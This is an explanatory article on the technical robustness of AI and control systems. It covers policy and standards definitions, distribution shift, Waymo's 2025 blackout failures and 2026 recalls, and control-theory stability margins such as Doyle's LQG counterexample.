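# Technical robustness of AI systems: exceptional conditions, distribution shift and repeatable outputs

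## What technical robustness means

Technical robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep working outside its nominal conditions, which are those its makers designed, trained and tested it for. Robustness is an old term in engineering. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)* reprints a 2010 definition that covers any system or component that still functions correctly despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". The phrase "technical robustness" comes mainly from European AI policy, and people use it for three demands from separate fields. A system can meet one of them and fail the other two. Control engineers want a machine to keep working in exceptional conditions, such as an overload or a dead sensor. Machine-learning researchers want a model to stay accurate when its data change. Investigators and auditors want to run a case again, get the same output and find out what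 produced it.

### Feedback loops and trained models

A control system measures a process and acts on it. In a robot arm that lifts parcels off a warehouse belt, for example, a sensor reads the angle of a joint. The controller, the part that turns measurements into actions, compares the reading with the target angle, and a motor pushes the joint to reduce the difference. This cycle, called a feedback loop, repeats many times a second. In its simplest form, the controller computes u = K(r − y), where r is the target angle, y is the measured angle, u is the push from the motor, and K is a number the engineer chooses.

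The loop already provides a good deal of robustness. The controller doesn't need a measurement of each parcel's weight, because a heavy parcel makes the joint sag, which increases r − y and makes the motor push harder, though a rule this simple leaves some of the sag. But the engineer chose K for a particular arm, and the controller's only information about the joint's angle is the sensor's reading. If the sensor sticks at a reading below the desired angle, r − y never reaches zero and the motor keeps pushing.

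The arm also has to tell a box from a bag. Nobody knows how to write a formula for that, so developers train a model. They collect images labelled with the right answers, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. The training distribution is the population the images came from, including how often each kind of image occurs. Here, that population is one warehouse with its particular mix of suppliers and lamps. Developers keep some of the images out of training, and the share of these that the model gets right is its accuracy on held-out data. Measuring this helps them detect a model that has merely memorised its training examples.

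A good score of this kind can be very precise but a poor guide to how the model will perform in use. If the model gets 95% of 10,000 held-out images right, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points, so the score is a precise estimate of accuracy on the population the developers sampled. But if one parcel in ten then arrives in reflective film, which none of the images showed, overall accuracy becomes 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × b, where b is the accuracy on film-wrapped parcels. The test didn't measure b, so overall accuracy could be anywhere from 85.5% to 95.5%. Testing another 100,000 images from the original population would reduce the standard error but not the uncertainty about b.

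### From the 2019 guidelines to the AI Act

The phrase "technical robustness" became widely used through *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission had appointed. The guidelines set out seven requirements, including "technical robustness and safety", which has four components: resilience to attack, a fallback plan (simpler behaviour that a system switches to when its normal operation cannot be trusted), accuracy, and reliability together with reproducibility. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk commented on the 2018 draft in *CSER advice to EU High-Level Expert Group on AI*. They noted that robustness and safety each have an extensive research field and argued that they work best as stand-alone requirements, but the final text puts them under one heading.

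*Recital 27* of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, refers to the guidelines and describes them as non-binding. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law.) *Recital 75* calls technical robustness "a key requirement for high-risk AI systems". It covers harmful behaviour that arises from limitations in the system or its surroundings, such as errors, faults, inconsistencies and unexpected situations. The remedies may be technical or organisational, and they include mechanisms that safely interrupt operation when the system meets certain anomalies or leaves "certain predetermined boundaries".

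The EU AI Act defines robustness more narrowly than the guidelines do. Recital 74 lists accuracy and cybersecurity separately from robustness, whereas the expert group had treated accuracy and resistance to attack as parts of it. The recital also leaves out reproducibility. It says instead that systems should "perform consistently throughout their lifecycle", which is a weaker requirement because a model can hold 95% accuracy for years while giving different answers to the same case on different days. The binding duties are in Article 15, but the technical standards meant to specify them have been delayed, as the Council of the European Union acknowledged when it amended the Act in 2026.

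### A sentence with four blanks

Neither the guidelines nor the recitals contain a test that a system could pass or fail. The philosophers of science Freiesleben and Grote supply the missing parts in a relational definition, on which Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, build their own account of robustness under the AI Act. It has four terms. The target is whatever ought to stay stable, and the modifier is whatever changes. The domain is the range of changes that count, and the tolerance is how much movement in the target people will accept. In symbols, the target is robust if

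d(T, Tₘ) ≤ α for every m in D,

where T is the target as it stands, Tₘ is the target after someone sets the modifier to m, d measures the difference between them, D is the domain and α the tolerance. Nobody has to carry out every change in D. The claim concerns what would happen if they did.

The words "for every" make this a worst-case standard. If the parcel model loses one percentage point of accuracy with each of eleven suppliers and thirty points with a twelfth, its average loss is about 3.4 points, which is within a tolerance of five. The model is still not robust under the definition, because its loss with the twelfth supplier exceeds the tolerance.

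The same definition works as a sentence with blanks: *the [target] changes by no more than [tolerance] when [modifier] takes any value in [domain]*. For the warehouse arm, with invented figures, the three demands come out like this:

- Exceptional conditions: the distance by which the gripper misses its mark grows by no more than 3 mm when the load takes any value from 0 to 15 kg, although the engineers tuned the controller for 5 kg.
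- Changed data: the share of parcels that the camera model identifies correctly falls by no more than two percentage points when the parcels come from any of the warehouse's twelve suppliers, four of whom contributed no training images.
- Repeatable outputs: the grip point that the software picks changes by nothing at all when an engineer feeds in the same stored image again, at any hour and whatever other work the computer is doing.

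For repeatability, the change should not affect the result, so the natural tolerance is zero, whereas the other two sentences allow some tolerance because the changes they describe could reasonably affect it. The demand for an explanation fits the sentence even less well, because an explanation is an account of what produced an output, and that account can be stable but wrong. Still, PANELFIT's *Reliability and reproducibility*, part of a set of European guidelines, warns that when nobody can reproduce a result, its explainability may suffer too.

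Tamponi and colleagues ask two simpler questions: robustness of what, and robustness to what. To answer the first, a developer has to choose which errors matter, because a system that keeps the wrong performance measure stable is not robust in practice. A video filter for children should keep precision stable, meaning the share of the videos it lets through that are harmless, even if it blocks some acceptable ones. A system that spots shoplifters may need to keep recall stable, meaning the share of actual shoplifters it catches, if the shop can tolerate false alarms.

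For "to what", they compare two studies that look almost alike. Both used convolutional neural networks, a standard design for image recognition, to find disease in medical images, and both used the same score (the chance that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one). In the first study, on kidney cancer in tissue slides, researchers tested robustness with six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. In the second, on tuberculosis, researchers trained the model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Passing the first test would give no evidence about how a model would do on the second.

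The two questions are easier to remember than the four-part definition, but they are not enough on their own. "Robust in its accuracy to changes in lighting" answers both, yet a tester cannot test it without knowing how dark the warehouse may get and how much accuracy may fall. Tamponi and colleagues ask for tolerable deviations as a further step, but it seems safer to keep all four parts in the definition.

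### Why no system works "under any circumstances"

Early standards did not specify the conditions in which an AI system must be robust. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2021) define robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances", and they add a note so that the definition does not exclude hardware failure. Their quality model for AI systems uses the same phrase, according to the software-architecture site arc42.

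Taken literally, the definition excludes every system. A robot arm's motor has a maximum force, and the arm drops any load that needs more. Trained models fall short for a logical reason. If a model gets even one kind of input wrong, it could meet only inputs of that kind, and its accuracy would then be zero. If it makes no mistakes, someone can still change what the right answer is. For example, a warehouse might decide that red tape, which used to mark ordinary parcels, will now mark fragile ones. Unless the image also carries some sign of the new rule, the model will give the old answer, which is now wrong. Retraining fixes that case, but the same argument applies to the retrained model.

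Engineers cannot steadily approach the ideal by adding protections either. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, argue that complexity in advanced technology exists mainly to create robustness, and that this complexity can itself create new fragility. For example, a second angle sensor protects the arm if the first fails, but it requires software to choose which sensor's reading to use, and that software can choose wrongly.

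In a draft on statistical testing, ISO/IEC (2025) repeat the phrase "under any circumstances" but call it a "general goal" that involves several properties. The draft requires assessors to document the intended domain of use and state whether a test concerns unusual conditions inside that domain or conditions outside it. Where the method needs it, they must also specify whether the output should stay identical or may change within a limit. For tests that measure a drop in performance, they must set the threshold beforehand. The draft's running example is a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Background chatter and a cheap microphone are conditions inside its domain, while Austrian German is outside it. Testing the recogniser on Austrian German tells users what to expect if they use it for that purpose, but does not make that part of its intended use.

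A bounded claim can be true but worthless if the bounds are too narrow. For example, the arm will pass if its maker declares a domain of 4.9 to 5.1 kg. The draft calls for written reasons for the choice of disturbances and thresholds, which helps, but the organisation still chooses them. The domain should be based on the loads that actually arrive on the belt, and someone should set it before seeing how the arm performs.

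A harder difficulty is that robustness is partly meant to cope with conditions nobody listed. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the American standards agency NIST, uses the milder wording "a variety of circumstances", but it extends the goal to uses that nobody initially anticipated. In unexpected settings, NIST asks that the system perform in ways that minimise potential harm to people. Recital 75 similarly refers to safe interruption outside set boundaries. A workable requirement therefore has two tiers. The system must keep its performance within the tolerance inside the stated domain, while outside it the system may give up performance but must not do damage. The second tier depends on the system, or a person watching it, noticing that it has left the domain. ISO/IEC make this explicit for systems that hand control to an operator, where testing should measure how well the system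 detects unfamiliar input.

### Robustness and its neighbours

Authors in this field do not consistently distinguish robustness from several related terms. Accuracy is the easiest to separate. A model that classifies parcels may be 99% accurate under the lamps used in training and useless when the warehouse replaces them. Conversely, a model that answers "box" for every image will be right equally often under any lamp, so its accuracy is perfectly robust to lighting but still poor. Robustness measures how much performance changes from a baseline, so it is useful only when the baseline is good.

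Generalisation, in the strict statistical sense, means doing well on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. A tuberculosis model could generalise to new patients in Shenzhen but fail on American X-rays, in which case it is not robust to the change of population. Conversely, a model that has memorised its training images and guesses on all others fails to generalise in Shenzhen, but does no worse in America. NIST treats "robustness" and "generalizability" as synonyms. That is defensible if generalisation includes new distributions, but it obscures the difference between doing well on new patients from the same population and doing well on patients from a different one.

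By the definition of reliability that NIST adopts, an item is reliable if it does its job without failing for a stated period in stated conditions. A robot arm that runs for ten years in a heated hall but seizes up on its first morning in a cold store is reliable but not robust to cold. One that works from −25 °C to 40 °C but wears out its gearbox in a month is robust to temperature but not reliable. *Robustness*, a handbook entry by Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, makes the same distinction and treats wear and failures in normal operation as matters of reliability.

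The term "resilience" is used less consistently. NIST defines it as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. By that definition, an arm that cuts out at every dip in the mains voltage and restarts itself three seconds later is resilient but not robust. An arm that works through ordinary dips but needs a technician after a deep one is robust to ordinary dips but not resilient. A draft by ISO/IEC (2024) defines resilience more broadly, as the ability to provide required capability in the face of adversity, and notes that the required capability may itself differ under adversity. This definition comes close to the two-tier demand above, which is one reason "robustness" and "resilience" are so often used interchangeably.

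Safety concerns harm, so a robot arm that never moves is safe, even though it is useless. An arm that keeps its speed and precision under all conditions, even when a person steps into its path, is robust in its performance but dangerous. Stopping is not always safe either, since an aircraft's control system cannot simply switch off in flight. *Safety and Robustness*, an entry in the same handbook, therefore includes in its definition of safety how a system stops operating and what happens when it does.

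Security concerns deliberate harm. A warehouse may encrypt all its data and lock every port, yet its robot arm may still misread parcels when the lens fogs up. Another arm may work reliably in fog, cold and overload even though anyone on the wireless network can copy customers' addresses from its camera images. Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues exclude such breaches from robustness because they don't affect the arm's work. They include attacks that make the system malfunction, such as images altered to fool a model, so the two concepts overlap there. In terms of the definition, an attacker searches the domain for a value of m that breaks the claim. Fog and worn lamps aren't chosen by an attacker, so how often each condition occurs also matters.

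## What counts as an exceptional condition

If a system must perform fully inside its operating domain but only avoid harm outside it, the domain's boundary determines which requirement applies. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. For the warehouse arm, it might be loads up to 15 kg and temperatures between 5 and 35 °C. For a driverless car, it is a list of roads, speeds and weather conditions, which the industry calls the operational design domain. In California the list has legal force. A company that wants to carry passengers without a driver must submit a statement and map of the domain that the Department of Motor Vehicles approved. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, discusses this rule in a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission.

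An exceptional condition is any condition outside the nominal ones that the system may still meet in use. It can lie inside the system's domain, because the domain states where the makers intend the system to work, and they may not have prepared it for every condition there.

Four kinds of trouble are worth separating, because they come to light in different ways:

| What goes wrong | Warehouse arm | Driverless car | How it comes to light |
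|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance: an outside influence, while every part works | Someone bumps the arm | A gust pushes the car sideways | The measured position departs from the target |
| Fault: a defect in a part | The angle sensor sticks | A camera goes dead | A self-test or a second sensor |
| Situation outside the domain | A 20 kg parcel | Snow, for a car approved only for rain | A comparison with the stated limits |
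| Unforeseen situation inside the domain | Two 6 kg parcels taped together | A traffic light that someone is carrying down the street | Often only the consequences |

A disturbance is exceptional only when it is larger than the engineers allowed for, since feedback loops routinely correct small ones. Unforeseen situations within the system's operating domain are the hardest to detect. For example, if two parcels taped together weigh 12 kg, which is under the weight limit, and every sensor passes its self-test, no alarm goes off until the second parcel swings loose.

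Whether a condition counts as a fault or as part of the surroundings also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. A dead traffic light is a fault in the city's signal network, but it is part of a self-driving car's surroundings, and the car has to deal with it even when the car itself has no defect.

### The grid in ISO 21448

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken. These hazards come from "functional insufficiencies", meaning that the specification left something out or that the sensors and software do not perform well enough to meet it. Faults are covered by a separate series, ISO 26262, and ISO 21448 also excludes cybersecurity threats.

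ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether the car behaves safely in them. Ansys, a maker of simulation software, describes the four resulting areas. A car that brakes correctly for a pedestrian on a crossing is in a known, safe scenario. If the developers have found that low sun blinds its camera, that scenario is known and unsafe. Unknown scenarios are those nobody on the team has thought of, and the car will handle some of them safely by luck. The rest are unknown and unsafe, and the standard's main aim is to shrink that area.

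Developers first have to discover an unknown hazardous scenario, for instance through road tests or simulation, but discovery alone doesn't make it safer. They then have to reduce the risk. ISO lists several measures for this, including modifying the system, restricting its functions and handing over authority, for example to a human driver.

The grid can hide risks that arise only across a fleet. Ansys describes scenarios as stories about situations "the vehicle might encounter", in the singular. A developer who considers only one vehicle can classify a scenario as known and safe after testing one car, even though the same scenario is unsafe when three hundred cars meet it in the same hour. ISO includes remote assistance in the standard's scope wherever it can affect a vehicle's decisions and lead to hazards, so this kind of analysis can cover a shortage of remote helpers, but only if someone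 thinks to include it.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a fire at a PG&E substation contributed to an outage that cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area, where many traffic lights were dark. The cars follow a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post published three days later, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

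The rule had an extra step, however. In some cases the car's software sends a request to a remote assistance agent, a person who confirms that it is safe to proceed, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo's lawyer told the state commission in January that the company had deliberately biased this step towards asking, early in its deployment, and that it had worked in smaller outages. (His account is in the transcript, CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026).)

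By Waymo's account, it worked again for several hours. At about 5 pm requests rose well above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Over the whole period it logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them the car drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it.

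That count overstates the trouble with dark signals because it includes stops for congestion and awkward merges. It also doesn't distinguish a two-minute stop from an hour-long one, and Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

The city's own evidence is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. The agency cautions that the city doesn't keep its records for this purpose, and that it is hard to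 separate the harm caused by the cars from the harm caused by the outage.

The backlog does not seem to be the whole explanation. Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, and found a Waymo blocking traffic. They had to move it to make room for other crews.

### How a backlog forms

Nobody outside Waymo can reconstruct the queue because the company hasn't published how many requests arrived per minute. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that none of the seven driverless-car companies Senator Markey questioned disclosed how often remote assistants step in. The mechanism is simple enough to show with invented numbers.

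Suppose 20 helpers each need 30 seconds per request, so that together they clear 40 a minute. If 35 requests a minute come in, few cars wait long. If 60 come in, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 600 / 40 = 15 minutes. In general, if a requests arrive each minute and helpers clear c, with a greater than c, a car that asks after t minutes of overload waits

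w = (a − c)t / c

minutes. With these numbers, every minute of overload adds half a minute to the wait. The intersections, the cars and the helpers are the same at 35 requests a minute as at 60. A test that sends one car to one dark signal on an ordinary day would pass, and would be no guide to what happens when hundreds of cars meet dark signals together.

The backlog also continues after its cause ends. If requests drop to 20 a minute after that half-hour, helpers need another half-hour to clear the 600 waiting requests. In San Francisco, most reports of stuck cars came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A backlog could explain that timing, but so could gridlock and slow towing.

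Real queues can be worse than this one because stuck cars create more stuck cars. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed in images of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others. He suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. He also speculates that poor handling of the queue could have added to the delay. The invented example supports this. If six of the 60 requests each minute come from cars that block a lane, helpers who take those six first can answer them almost at once, and the long waits fall on cars that aren't blocking anyone. Waymo later told the supervisors that it was creating a triage system.

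Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles. That may be plenty when cars request help at different times for unrelated reasons, because demand then roughly averages out. In a blackout, hundreds of cars request help for the same reason in the same hour, so staffing based on average demand is too low.

A condition that a system handles in isolation can be exceptional when it occurs in many places at once. San Francisco is good evidence of this, even allowing for the car at the substation. Being robust to one dark traffic signal doesn't make a system robust to dark signals across a third of the city, so a domain description that mentions dark signals without saying how many omits the variable that mattered. Two of Waymo's remedies address this problem. The company now gets an internal alert when requests about dead signals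 suddenly increase, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. In the example, cutting requests from 60 to 40 a minute stops the backlog growing, as would hiring ten more helpers.

Poor connections may also have slowed the answers. The outage knocked out cellular networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported, and several experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with remote staff. Waymo partly confirmed this at first, when a spokesperson blamed some of the delays on the outage's scale and its "impact on local connectivity". *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) quotes the spokesperson's email. Waymo's blog post and its January filing mention only the volume of requests. It seems fair to conclude that poor connections played some part, but no public evidence shows how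 large a part. This matters because extra helpers are useless to a car that cannot reach them. An outage that increases the need for help and also cuts the link to it is a common-cause failure, which a backup has to be designed around.

### Was stopping the right response?

A car at a dark intersection should wait for confirmation if the probability that crossing without it ends in a crash, multiplied by the harm of a crash, is greater than the harm of standing still.

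In an example with invented values, a crash does 10,000 units of harm and a stationary car on a quiet night does 1, so the car should wait if p is above 1 in 10,000. In a blackout, when dozens of stalled cars have already clogged the streets that ambulances need, one more does 20 units of harm, and the threshold rises to 1 in 500. A car that puts its risk at 1 in 1,000 should wait on the quiet night and cross in the blackout, although it has the same view of the same junction. Its cameras can't measure S, which depends on what the rest of the fleet is doing.

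This is the best argument against what happened in San Francisco, but it isn't conclusive, because a blackout also raises p. Waymo's filing mentions erratic behaviour by other drivers, and an error at a crowded junction can kill someone. Spencer Penn, a former Waymo product manager, told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that it would have been worse if the cars had kept driving aimlessly and caused damage. He believed they "took the safe option and pulled over". Many did pull over, and Gizmodo argues that Waymo's later decision to park its cars and bring them back in waves was reasonable, even though photographs of the parked cars made the failure look worse.

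Penn's defence doesn't cover the other cars, which stopped in live lanes. Smith's objection concerns the "minimal risk condition", the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. He wants the definition to set a minimum standard, so that not every standstill qualifies. He says a system that pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't should arguably be classed on the industry's automation scale as level 3, which relies on a human to take over, rather than level 4, which doesn't.

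Sending a request and waiting a few seconds was defensible for any single car, but this approach assumed that an answer would come promptly. After several minutes without one, the car needed a better option than waiting, such as pulling over or crossing under the ordinary four-way rule.

Waymo's decisions are harder to defend than its cars' behaviour. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and apparently no software failure in the cars. Waymo kept its service open for almost an hour after requests surged. At a city hearing in March 2026, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager said the company did not immediately cancel trips and pause the service because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. Getting riders to their destinations is a good reason to finish trips already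 under way, but a weaker reason to keep accepting new ones.

### Cars that should have stopped

Waymo's recalls in 2026 involve the opposite error. On 20 April an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed and drove in. The flood swept it away (The Washington Times, 2026), but nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. In the recall notice it filed with the federal road-safety regulator (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026), Waymo wrote that the cars "may slow but not stop" on higher-speed roads.

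Waymo's interim remedy took effect the same day. It narrowed the cars' approved scope of operation, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them from driving where and when flooding was more likely on fast roads. Under ISO 21448, this is a functional restriction. It is quick and needs no improvement in the driving software, but it only works if someone can predict where the floods will be. When Waymo filed the notice in May, it was still developing a final remedy.

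The other recall, of 3,871 vehicles, concerned freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reviewed six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company took its cars off freeways and had updated the software in every affected vehicle by 29 June. The new version is better at recognising construction zones, gives them higher priority, and slows the car when it may be in one.

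The problem continued after the update. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited three cars that had entered restricted construction zones and one that had tried to get past a highway patrol car holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Days later Waymo issued two more recalls, each for a defect in its driving system. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recalls covered 4,488 vehicles and that the defects led cars to enter closed freeway lanes and fail to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had counted 11 entries into closed lanes and had no final fix, so it kept the cars off freeways, according to Hale (2026),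 in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*.

Making the cars more cautious would not have solved both kinds of problem. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there on 18 November, a week or so before those recalls, because several cars that could not get through flooded streets had caused traffic jams. In San Antonio, by contrast, the car had gone into the water. A company that only changes the threshold for stopping reduces one of these errors but increases the other. To reduce both, it needs better information, such as a current map of closures and floods, or something better for the car to do than stop in the road.

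### Rare, or outside what the design assumed

Experts disagreed about what to call the blackout. Waymo described it as "novel". The roboticist Rodney Brooks called it an edge case, meaning something the developers hadn't considered. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios, "This is not an edge case. California loses power all the time." Smith called it "unusual – but still foreseeable". They agree on most of the facts, but Brooks was describing what the design took into account, while Cummings was describing how often the power goes out.

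Outsiders can check how rare a condition is, which is one advantage of using rarity to define exceptional conditions. A regulator can count power cuts without access to Waymo's design documents, and a company can't make power cuts rarer by failing to plan for them. Frequency also has to guide spending on preparation, because nobody can prepare equally for everything.

But rarity is a poor guide to which conditions a system will fail to handle. Road works are common, and Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to handle them. Rarity also changes with the size of the fleet. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year meets a once-in-a-million-miles event about once a century. Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week in February 2026, so the fleet would meet it about four times a week, with no change in any car's design. Rarity also depends on how an event is described. The same afternoon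 in San Francisco could be described as a traffic signal losing power, which is an everyday event in a large state, or as a third of the city losing power, which is not.

Defining an exceptional condition as one that breaks an assumption the makers relied on, however often it occurs, avoids these problems. By that standard, a single dark traffic signal was a nominal condition for Waymo's cars, while the surge of simultaneous requests was exceptional.

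The first of two objections to this is that it seems to reward carelessness, because a company that assumes a great deal can call almost any failure exceptional. But the word only describes the condition and does not excuse the failure. Whether the company should have foreseen the condition is a separate question, on which Cummings and Smith seem to be right. SFMTA similarly argues that widespread power cuts and earthquakes will happen, whether or not people call them "edge cases" or "novel challenges".

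The other, more practical objection is that many assumptions are never written down, and people discover them when they fail. Waymo's confirmation step relied on agents answering promptly, but a city planner could not have learned from its public documents before the outage how many cars could request confirmation at once. If a company states such an assumption as a number, for example that agents will answer within 30 seconds for up to 40 requests a minute, its staff and the city can compare it with the likely demand in a citywide outage before one occurs. SFMTA has asked regulators for something similar, with emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet and joint exercises where companies and public agencies test them.

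## How a controller stays stable when its model of the world is wrong

An engineer designs a controller using a model of the process, a set of equations for how the process responds to each action. The model is always slightly wrong, because loads vary, motors age and computers take time to handle each reading. Small model errors usually make the control slightly worse. Beyond a certain size, they cause each correction to make the next deviation from the target larger, and the control loop is unstable. The stability margin is how far the real process can differ from the model before that happens. Engineers can calculate it before turning the machine on, so it is one of the few assumptions about robustness that they can routinely state as a number.

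### One loop, with and without a delay

Let x be the distance between the warehouse arm's joint and its target. At each step k the controller applies a push u(k), and the joint moves by b times that push:

x(k+1) = x(k) + b·u(k), where u(k) = −g·x(k).

b is a property of the arm, and the engineer chooses g, which plays the role of K in the earlier formula. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x(k+1) = (1 − bg)·x(k), so each step multiplies the distance by 1 − bg. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so bg must lie between 0 and 2. If b is 1, the fastest choice is g = 1, which brings the joint to its target in one step.

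If the measurement arrives one step late, so that u(k) = −g·x(k−1), the loop settles only if bg lies between 0 and 1. With b = 1 and g = 1 again, and both the starting distance and the previous reading equal to 1, the next distances are 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, and then the pattern repeats. The joint reaches its target in one step, but the controller is still acting on the old reading and pushes it past the target. With g = 0.5, the distances are 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125, 0, and the swings die away.

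In the delayed loop with g = 0.5, the real b could be almost twice the engineer's estimate before the arm became unstable. Engineers call this factor the gain margin and usually give it in decibels, where a factor of two is about 6 dB. With g = 1, the delayed loop has no gain margin, although without the delay it stays stable for b up to almost 2. A second measure, the phase margin, is the extra lag a repeating signal can pick up going round the loop before the loop becomes unstable, measured in degrees of a cycle.

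### An optimal controller with almost no margin

The setting g = 1 is the best possible for an arm without a delay, but it fails with any delay. In the 1970s, control engineers wanted to know whether the standard method of optimal design, which minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort, could fail in the same way. Researchers had proved that if the controller can measure everything that matters about the process, this method guarantees a gain margin of 6 decibels and a phase margin of 60 degrees.

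Real controllers can rarely measure every quantity they need, so engineers add a Kalman filter, a program that uses the model to estimate the missing quantities from noisy readings. They call the combined design LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian). Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that this design has no guaranteed margins.

The proof is a counterexample, a small process with two state variables. Let m be the strength of the real actuator divided by the strength in the model, so that m = 1 if the model is right. The loop can be stable only if

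m < 1 + 1/(d·f), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Here q is the weight the designer gives to errors relative to control effort, and σ is the assumed strength of the random disturbances. With q and σ both equal to 1, an actuator 6% stronger than the model makes the loop unstable. With both equal to 10,000, an excess of about 0.01% is enough. No real motor matches its data sheet that closely. The design is still optimal in the intended sense, because it minimizes the average penalty on errors and control effort when m is exactly 1.

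Doyle pointed out that engineers had often raised these two quantities, believing that this made a design less sensitive, but in his example it destroys the margin. Many LQG designs have comfortable margins, but he concluded that designers have to check each one, as users of older methods always had. As a remedy, he suggested designing the filter as if the process were noisier than it is, which widens the margin but makes the estimates somewhat less accurate.

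### Designing for a set of processes

An engineer can also design for a set of possible processes from the start, rather than design for one model and check the margin afterwards. Suppose the engineer knows only that the arm's b lies between 0.5 and 2 and that measurements may arrive one step late. Stability with b = 2 and a delay requires g to be below 0.5, so the engineer might choose 0.4, which keeps the arm stable for every constant b in the range, with or without the delay. Designing for a wider set generally slows control of the process that the engineer thinks most likely. If that process has b = 1 and no delay, g = 1 would bring the joint to its target in one step, while g = 0.4 takes about nine steps to reduce the distance to 1% of its initial value.

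In a real machine the error is rarely a single wrong number. Arms bend, gears have play, and the engineer may not know what form the error takes. The small-gain condition deals with this by splitting the loop into two blocks. One block, M, is the loop as designed, which the engineer knows. The other, Δ, is the difference between the real process and the model, and the engineer knows only a limit on its size. Each block's output is the other's input. The gain of a block is the largest factor by which it can increase the size of any signal, and the loop is stable if

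gain(M) × gain(Δ) < 1.

A signal then shrinks on each trip round the loop, whatever Δ contains. In the delayed loop with g = 0.5, for an estimated b of 1, the gain of M is √2, or about 1.41. The condition therefore allows any error in b smaller than 1/1.41, or 71%, so b may be anywhere between about 0.3 and 1.7 and may keep changing within those limits while the arm moves. If b is constant, the exact upper limit is 2, so the condition is stricter than necessary. An engineer who relies on it gives up some performance to guard against errors that may never occur.

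H-infinity design uses this condition to choose a controller. A computer searches for the controller that minimises the largest amplification at any frequency (the H-infinity norm), so that the loop stays stable for the largest possible Δ. LQG, by contrast, minimises an average over random noise. Engineers usually specify how inaccurate the model could be at each frequency, since a model of an arm may be excellent for slow movements and useless for vibrations. This estimate is the method's weak point, because if the real Δ is larger than the engineer assumed, the proof is still valid but doesn't cover the real process.

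### What feedback cannot remove

No method of design, however clever, can suppress disturbances at every frequency. For each frequency ω, let S(ω) be the size of a disturbance's effect with feedback divided by its size without, so that values below 1 mean the feedback helps. Hendrik Bode found that for a stable process

∫ ln S(ω) dω = 0,

where the integral runs over all frequencies. Any range where S is below 1 must be paid for by another range where it is above 1. For an unstable process the right-hand side is positive, so the amplification outweighs the suppression.

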